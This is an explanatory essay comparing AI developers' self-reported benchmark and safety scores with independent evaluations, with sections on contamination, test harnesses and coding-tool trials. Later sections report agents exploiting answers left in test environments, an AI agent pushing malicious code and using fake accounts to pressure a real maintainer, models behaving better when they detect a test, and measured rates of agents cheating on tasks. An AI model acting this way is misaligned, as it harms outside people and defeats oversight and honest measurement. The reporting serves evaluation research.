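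Allcott's predictions of the savings at the later sites were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. He based them on ten large randomized trials in different parts of the country, which would normally count as strong evidence, and on detailed household data, including income, house size and type of heating. One method of adjustment made the forecast worse, because more of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more at the first sites. In a nationwide programme, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

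Some of the selection was deliberate. Utilities often began with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut, then extended the programme to others. But much of it was unplanned. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers also responded more. Many investor-owned utilities waited for early results, and their customers responded less. According to Allcott, neither Opower nor the utilities knew at the start how the effect would vary between utilities.

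Opower's own analysts calculated the later, lower figures, using procedures they had agreed on with Allcott, so the drop did not come from a change of evaluator either. If an independent team had run those later trials, a reader could easily have mistaken the same drop for proof that Opower had exaggerated.

Medicine has the same problem. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part in the trials. Allcott cites this as a case where some patients might have done better with drugs.

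### New questions for AI models

For an AI model, the equivalent of a new hospital is a new set of questions. Developers and researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years, so they may tune their models to those particular questions. A more direct problem is contamination, which means that test questions or answers are in the model's training data or testing environment.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had been the main benchmark for image recognition. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newest models did not lose the most, which suggests that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their models to the old photographs.

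The new photographs seem to have been slightly harder, so the independent test made the models look worse than they were. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the photographs, and estimated that about 3.6 points remained unexplained.

In 2024, the company Scale AI did the same for language models with GSM1k, a set of over a thousand new school arithmetic problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a popular public set. In the final version of the study, the worst-affected models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. The order of the models again stayed largely the same. A buyer relying on GSM8K would usually have chosen the same model as with GSM1k, but would have overestimated some of the weaker ones.

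Some evaluators use questions too new to be in any training data, rather than keeping a test private as CAISI did with PortBench. In 2025 the MathArena project tested models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems came out. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on AIME 2024, an older contest, though the best models also did well on new and harder ones. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research questions that they had answered but not published. OpenAI initially thought an internal model had probably solved six, but lowered this to five after outside experts found one proof wrong. With only ten questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so such tests are more useful for detecting contamination than for ranking models.

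New questions do not help if the answers are in the test environment. In January 2026 the developer of IQuest-Coder, a Chinese coding model, reported a score of 81.4% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. The test's copies of the software still contained a record of later changes, including the programmers' own fixes, and the model sometimes looked up those fixes. After users noticed this, the developer corrected the score to 76.2%, a difference of 26 of the test's 500 tasks.

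### Two trials of AI coding help

Two randomized trials of AI tools for programmers seem to contradict each other. In 2023 researchers from GitHub, Microsoft and MIT reported that programmers with GitHub's Copilot finished a task in 56% less time. In 2025 METR, which sells no coding tools, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. It would be easy to read this as an evaluation gap, but the trials differ in almost every other way too:

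| | GitHub and Microsoft, 2023 | METR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelance programmers | 16 experienced contributors to open-source projects |
| Work | One small web server, written from scratch | 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well |
| Tool | Copilot, which suggested code as they typed | Mostly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison | Other programmers without Copilot | The same programmers' tasks without AI |
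| Standard for finished work | Passing automated tests | Meeting the project's own standards |
| Effect on time | 56% less (interval 21% to 89% less) | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

A programmer starting a standard program from scratch can accept most of what the tool suggests, while one who has worked on a project for years already knows what to change and has to check the AI's code against rules the AI may not have access to. This explanation fits the Copilot trial, where less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. Both results could be right, but nobody has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of work with both tools.

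In a third study, researchers from Microsoft and several universities gave Copilot to programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in trials covering nearly 5,000 people. Those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, or roughly 21% less time per task. Microsoft owns GitHub, which develops Copilot, so the developer was involved in this study too, but the gain in ordinary work was much smaller than on the web server task.

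METR's trial also showed that users can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. An AI developer that surveyed them would have honestly reported a benefit that the measured times contradict.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less. METR considers these figures unreliable because some programmers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger.

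## How large the gap is for AI capability scores

When a developer and an outside evaluator test the same AI model on the same benchmark, the developer's score is usually a little higher. The average difference is about 1 percentage point on GPQA Diamond, a test with fixed answers, and 5 points in a broader collection of matched scores. The broader collection probably includes many pairs in which the two sides ran the model differently.

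### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
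| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each model's gap by the standard error of that gap. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would count as statistically significant, and none went beyond 1.0. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

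The test is too weak to support that conclusion on its own. A gap would have to reach about 4 points for Grok 4, and about 6 for Opus 4.1, to count as significant, so a developer that had inflated its score by 3 points would have passed.

Pooling the models gives a better estimate. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed, and that pair is best left out. The other seven gaps average 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

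√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.0

By this calculation, the data are consistent with an average gap anywhere from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no gap.

The calculation also overstates the uncertainty. Much of Epoch's standard error comes from the chance selection of questions, but both sides used the same questions. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, much less than errors of 2 to 3 points would produce. Treating each gap as one observation gives a standard error of 1.0 ÷ √7, or about 0.4, and an interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

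So there is probably a small gap on these questions, of about two correct answers out of 198. Developers may pick slightly better settings or runs, or Epoch's set-up may produce slightly lower scores. Epoch looked for but found no signs that developers had used majority voting, which means asking a model the same question many times and submitting its most common answer.

### Closed and open models on MMLU

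An older and larger comparison, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024), tested 25 models on the 57-subject exam MMLU with HELM, an open evaluation framework from Stanford. The developers' scores were on average 0.7 points higher than HELM's. They were 3.1 points higher for the eight models that outsiders could reach only through a company's service, but 0.5 points lower for the 17 whose weights anyone can download.

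MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance cannot explain a 3-point difference. One possible reason is that developers of downloadable models take more care because anyone can repeat their tests. Mai and Liang also had more trouble testing the closed models fairly. Anthropic's service rejected their standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to answer with a single letter. The published scores for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 came from private versions that no outsider could test. The 3.1-point gap therefore includes differences in prompts and models as well as any exaggeration.

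Outside evaluators did not always agree. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Mai and Liang got 70.0%, and another outside team got 65.2%, so the gap was 1.8 or 6.6 points depending on the evaluator.

### Software tasks

The gaps are larger when a model has to use tools to complete a task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, part of the gap came from how Epoch AI ran the test. In February 2026, Epoch replaced its harness, changed the test environments and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the models it re-tested did significantly better after these changes.

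Some gaps remained. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post on the upgrade, gives the Epoch scores below and OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1. The other developers' scores are from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026), and the outside score for Opus 4.6 is from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside evaluator | Gap (points) |
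|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | Epoch AI | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 80% | 74% | Epoch AI | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% | CAISI | about 2 |

The gap for Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. *What a benchmark score actually measures*, by the testing company LayerLens, reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 70.6 and 72.8 in two runs with the same harness. The 8-point gap for GPT-5.1 is harder to explain by chance, and gu-log attributes it to the harness.

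The choice of tasks matters much less. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5. Epoch calculated that dropping its 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard by 0.1 points.

Three pairs are too few for an average, and people are more likely to write about large gaps than small ones. Some outside scores also match the developer's. For example, Digital Applied reports that the testing company Vals AI confirmed the 95.0% that Anthropic had announced for Claude Fable 5.

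### The 5-point average

In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) assembled a much larger set of pairs for SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship. Across 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores were 5.0 points higher than outside scores (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests; LLM Stats, a website that gathers developers' claims; and Epoch's database, which contains both kinds of score. Because these sources name models differently, Donahue had a language model decide which names referred to the same model and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, if the confidence was below 0.85, Donahue asked the language model three more times, at settings that made its answers increasingly random, and accepted the match if all three answers agreed. Donahue matched benchmark names the same way.

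Each pair then received a grade. Gold meant that the model, benchmark and test method all matched, Silver meant that one of them was uncertain, and Bronze meant that the two sides had explicitly used different methods.

The two scores in a pair did not generally come from the same harness. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, note that Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, so a pair with one of its scores matches the developer's method only approximately. Donahue compared methods using published details where they existed, and otherwise relied on a language model's judgement. Such details are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark that had both a developer's and an outsider's score. The records of the developers' scores included neither of two basic settings, how random and how long the model's answers could be, while the outsiders' records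 included 16.6% of this information.

The width of Donahue's interval also suggests mismatched methods. If the pairs are independent, their gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point for the seven GPQA gaps. Some of that spread is noise on short tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites work in which changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, moved scores on mathematics benchmarks by 5 to 15 points. But noise alone would lower as many gaps as it raised, so it can't produce an average gap of 5 points unless developers tend to publish their luckier runs.

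Developers may do something similar with prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most developers' scores were above the median the researchers got across a range of plausible prompts. A developer could produce this pattern without meaning to mislead anyone, by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

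Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models, rules of thumb for putting scores on a common scale, and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. If a developer's score at high reasoning effort were compared with an outsider's at low effort, the developer would appear to have exaggerated. The cut-off matters because a few very large gaps can greatly change the average.

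The published results also contradict each other. The methods page presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points (83.7% against 83.5% on GPQA Diamond) as typical of the mean, but the headline mean is 25 times as large. One possible explanation is that most gaps are tiny and a minority are huge. If three quarters of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and the rest averaged 19.4, the overall mean would be 5.0. That would fit the summary page, which describes the gaps as skewed towards large positive values. The sentence on the methods page could also be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, since the project's pages disagree on other numbers too. The conflict is unresolved, and it matters because a typical gap of 0.2 points would mean something very different from one of 5.

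The comparison between countries is uncertain for the same reason. Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, with a p-value of 0.29 on SPAR's summary page and 0.13 on the project's page. With gaps this varied and half the pairs from each country, the test would probably have missed a difference of less than about 3 points. The result is still evidence against the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate far more than American ones.

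Donahue's 5.0 and Epoch's 1.1 are compatible because Epoch ran one simple test itself, on one leading model per developer, while Donahue combined 15 benchmarks and relied on other people's test settings. Existing data could give a better estimate. Lin and Lin matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis to developers' scores for the same model on 13 benchmarks, more than four times as many pairs as Donahue had. But they used the pairs to study how to weight benchmarks and did not report an average gap.

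### What a matching score can hide

Even if the scores matched perfectly, the developer could still have had an advantage on the questions themselves. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raises this concern because OpenAI paid for it and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's results on the material OpenAI has with its results on the material Epoch keeps back.

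| Part of FrontierMath | Solved, material OpenAI holds | Solved, material held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% | 55% |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Epoch held back the solutions to only 53 problems in the easier tiers, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could have gone undetected in those tiers.

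The problem is worse for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, which repeating the test can't reveal. OpenAI recommends the newer SWE-Bench Pro, where scores are much lower; Opus 4.6, for example, gets 53.4% according to Digital Applied. SWE-Bench Pro also has harder tasks in more programming languages, so the 27-point drop from the model's SWE-bench Verified score isn't an evaluation gap.

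### How many scores outsiders have checked

The broadest count comes from *Evaluation Cards*, which by June 2026 had collected 101,955 results covering 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of those combinations, only one party had reported a score.

The only party to report a score is often an outsider, so the 98% figure does not mean that 98% of developers' claims are unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 383 of the 401 models had only outside scores, 6 had only a developer's score and 12 had both. Two thirds of the 18 models with a developer's score therefore also had an outside one. That share is probably lower on other benchmarks, because MMLU-Pro is popular and simple. Scores reported only by the developer were most common on benchmarks for AI agents, at 15.1%, where the choice of harness also matters most.

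When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That count includes disagreements between outside evaluators and doesn't account for chance. In one case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, another outside evaluator, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. The software that matches benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200.

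A mismatch can also make a developer seem to understate its results. GPT-5 scores 84.7% on the mathematics test MATH-500 according to LLM Stats, which collects developers' figures, and 98.9% according to Artificial Analysis. If the 84.7% is OpenAI's own figure, the gap is −14 points, but different settings or questions are a more likely explanation than OpenAI understating its model's performance.

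Few scores have an outside check when a model is released. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Digital Applied reported that on June 16, 2026, the LLM Stats leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified marked only one of its 100 scores as independently verified.

That label undercounts outside testing. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes a run in which the benchmark's own team tested current models with one simple harness. The Center for AI Safety also uses a single harness for every model, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Artificial Analysis now uses its own 1,000-question selection, HLE-Diamond, for one of its tests, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These choices make models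 easier to compare but leave fewer exact checks on developers' claims.

Developers change their methods too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on GPQA. On the AIME mathematics contest, OpenAI went from a majority vote of 64 answers to one of 8, and later let the model use tools. An outsider who copies the method used for one release may not be using the same method as the developer for the next.

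### What to subtract from a developer's score

Subtracting the same number of points from every developer's score would not correct for the gap, because a 5-point difference means far more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Donahue's average is also unsuitable for correcting the score on any one test, because the tests behind it differ too much and were matched too loosely.

On a question-and-answer test with an answer key, a reader can subtract a point or nothing from the developer's score. Ignoring small leads between models is more important. Lin and Lin compared pairs of models that had both scored at least 95% on a set of mathematics contests and differed by one correct answer. In a second batch of answers to the same questions, the order reversed in 8 of 32 comparisons.

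For software work and other tasks with tools, how much to deduct from the developer's score depends on how the buyer will use the model. A company that will use the developer's coding product can take the score roughly as it stands if the test used that product. A company that will use its own software should look for a score from a plain harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the outside scores were about 2 to 8 points lower for the three models above, but on ARC-AGI-3 the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points or more.

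A score from unusual settings calls for more caution. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10*, reports that OpenAI's research chief had attributed o3's 25% on FrontierMath to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computation on each answer. OpenAI also published a lower figure, which matched the 10% that Epoch later found, so anyone who used that figure would not have needed to adjust it downward.

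A buyer choosing between two models should take both scores from the same evaluator. If two developers overstate by the same amount, their scores still rank the models correctly, but comparing one developer's score with an independent score for a rival gives the first model an unearned lead. Donahue puts the American lead over China at between 1.4% and 6.8%, so an unearned 5-point advantage could erase most of that lead or double it.

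## How large the gap is for AI safety claims

Developers' capability scores tend to exceed outside ones by 1 to 5 points, but no one has published a comparable figure for AI safety claims. Developers and outsiders rarely report results from the same safety test. On some of these tests, there is also reason to expect the developer's result to be worse than the outsider's.

### When a low score is the flattering one

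Some safety tests measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network. A developer wants a high score when it is selling the model to programmers and a low one when it is arguing that the model is safe to release. For a danger test the subtraction therefore has to run the other way:

evaluation gap = independent score − developer's score

The gap is positive when the outsider finds more danger than the developer did.

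Weak elicitation lowers a model's score on both capability tests and danger tests. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks when run well. Its developer, using the best harness, gets 60%, while an outsider using a plain harness gets 45%. The outsider's score is 15 points lower, which makes the model look less capable but also safer than it is. If developers are usually better at running their own models and try equally hard on every test, their results should be more flattering than outsiders' on capability tests and less flattering on danger tests.

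The developer and the outside evaluator may not try equally hard. A developer that benefits from a low score can run the hacking tasks once with a plain set-up, get 30% and stop. An outsider who gets 45% will then report more danger than the developer did. Skill and self-interest both raise a developer's score on capability tests, but on danger tests skill raises the score and self-interest lowers it, so a gap of zero could mean that two errors have cancelled out. It is useful to check whether a company used the same harness for its safety tests as for its launch scores, because the harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points.

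| What the test measures | Flattering result | What can make the model look safer than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Few tasks completed | A weak harness, refusals, software faults |
| Safeguards against misuse | Few harmful answers | Testers who make little effort |
| Conduct while working | Few violations | Scenarios the model recognises as tests, monitors that miss violations |

Software faults can mislead in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated corporate network to test whether models can carry out attacks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on the hardest version. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one. An evaluator who marked that test as a failure would report 92% instead of 100% and understate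 the risk.

Failing every test doesn't prove that a model is safe either. A model that succeeds 22% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 12 tests in a row, and a real attacker can make more than 12 attempts.

### How rarely there are two results to compare

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is unusual because it lists the developer's own results beside the government's. It covers four areas, and the developer, Z.ai, had reported no results in three of them.

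| Area | Z.ai's claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | Strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
| Cyber capabilities | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Agent security | None | Probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
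| Safeguards | None | Mixed |

The only available comparison is therefore of a sales claim about coding. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87%. Z.ai's claim applied when the models used similar amounts of text, and CAISI's tests may not have matched that condition.

CAISI's agent security results for Z.ai compared well with those for other open-weight models. Agent security means resistance to hidden instructions meant to take over a model while it works. Z.ai could have used such a result in its marketing, so its silence is hard to explain as simple concealment. It may not have run the tests, or it may have thought customers would not care.

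CAISI also had to use different settings for different tests. It switched off the American companies' external filters for the capability tests, because a refused task would otherwise look like one the model couldn't do. It left the filters on for the security and safeguards tests, to match what the public gets. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on safety. Even if Z.ai had published a safeguards score from its service, comparing it with CAISI's score could have meant comparing two different products.

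A much larger survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), finds the same shortage of developers' results. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 contained only outsiders' results, 17 contained only developers' results and 20 contained both. The survey covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

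For each topic, the researchers scored how much detail a source gave: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Outsiders scored higher in all seven topics.

Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers selected sources. They searched for outside papers topic by topic, so they included a paper on bias because it had results on bias. A developer's release report, however, gets a zero for every topic it leaves out. A company that described two topics in full and skipped the other five would average only 0.86. But the overall developer average of 0.77 may overstate how much companies report. At release, university developers averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and government bodies 0.36, so the overall average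 probably includes fuller reports that developers published later.

These scores measure how much was reported, not how biased or polluting a model is. A developer that fully documented a badly biased model would get a 3. Reuel and colleagues can therefore show that developers publish far less about their safety results than outsiders do, but not whether developers' results are more flattering.

Interviews with ten representatives of model developers suggest why. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Outsiders can't supply all the missing information, because only the developer knows how much energy training used or how many people labelled the data. Working conditions came up in 8% of developers'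 release reports, and outsiders hardly covered them either.

The survey left out joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, which bodies like AISI and METR carry out with companies. These evaluations depend on the developer providing the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic for the first time released a model without sending it to AISI beforehand.

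### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies looked for the kinds of bad behaviour a model might show, but did not try to estimate how likely real harm was.

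An evaluation by a rival company is not independent. In the drug trials Oostrom studied, the gap between two competing companies' results was about twice the gap between a company's results and a neutral body's. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, two that tested each other's models would each have found the other's models worse than its own.

Anthropic's evaluation found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, VentureBeat reported, although GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often showed more concerning behaviour than either Claude model. Anthropic had relied partly on automated agents built on Claude, which would probably have favoured Claude if they favoured any model. But both companies had agreed to publish, and each knew that the other was testing its models at the same time, which gave both a reason to be polite.

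Results on hallucination, when a model states something false as fact, depend on whether one counts false answers per question asked or per answer given. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions when unsure of the answer, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and hallucinated much more. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the remaining 30 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong. The first gave 12 false answers and the second 40, but both were wrong in 40% of their answers. A company whose model refuses often would prefer to count per question, and its rival would prefer to count per answer.

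None of this is enough to calculate an evaluation gap. For o3, that would require results from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same scenarios with the same scoring, but each company used its own tests. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all. That is a good argument for having several evaluators, but it also means that two honest teams will often measure different things.

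### Two analyses of the July 2026 incident

AISI and Anthropic have come closer to a true pair of outside and developer evaluations by analysing the same runs of the same model. In July 2026, AISI was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who did not accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

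The two organisations agree on the count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run among the other 79, or about 1%. AISI listed 19 separate actions, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. With only 43 runs of one challenge, the true rate for Mythos 5 on that challenge could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. These runs are weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work.

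Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", even though it would have looked better if AISI's set-up was to blame. AISI, which had an interest in blaming the model, accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the conduct. Both statements are more credible because they go against the interests of the organisations that made them.

The two analyses were less separate than independent trials would be. AISI (2026) calls Anthropic's analysis independent, but the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) says the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. AISI has also given METR the transcripts for a third review.

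Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With each altered summary, they let the model continue the task in a sealed simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would be allowed and whom it would harm.

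After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the rules. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked after giving the right answer, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answer and action was clear in just three models.

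This experiment shows how large an evaluation gap on safety could be when only the kind of test differs and nobody misreports a result. A developer who tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have found that it usually recognised the harm. An outsider who gave it the same information and watched it work would have found that it attacked every time.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as better training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues lean partly towards awareness for Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack in these runs but more often reasoned that someone might be testing its behaviour. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to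 mean much.

If AISI is right, comparing a developer's score with an outsider's won't reliably show whether the developer's score is too good. A model that behaves well because it detects the test will do so for both evaluators, so their scores can match and both be too good.

Outsiders can also change what a developer finds in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first count was a quarter too low, apparently because the company had searched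 in a hurry.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Cheating by AI agents looks easier to compare, because several organisations now publish rates. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results below include some that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same test.

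| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, but that doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because repeated runs of one scenario are weak evidence of what would happen in a different one.

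To find an evaluation gap, a reader would look for the same measure in the developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, so a developer can't simply repeat the test and publish its own figure. Other evaluators' rates don't match Gray Swan's either, because they define cheating differently:

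| Evaluator | What counts |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary |
| AISI | Going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule |
| NIST (one of its categories) | Using information that the task was not meant to provide |

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating. It would not fall into NIST's category, because the agent used no forbidden information. Whether AISI would count it depends on the scope set in the instructions.

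The measured rates also depend on how cases are detected. AISI uses an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its rates as minimums. NIST had people confirm each case that its review tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cases the tool missed. NIST warns that its figures describe only what the tool detected.

Published rates of cheating on cybersecurity tests differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites a NIST finding of cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but its own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of all runs and the second is a share of successful runs only. Models in the study passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all runs,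 still some 50 times NIST's rate. The two audits covered different models and conditions, so neither figure can be substituted for the other.

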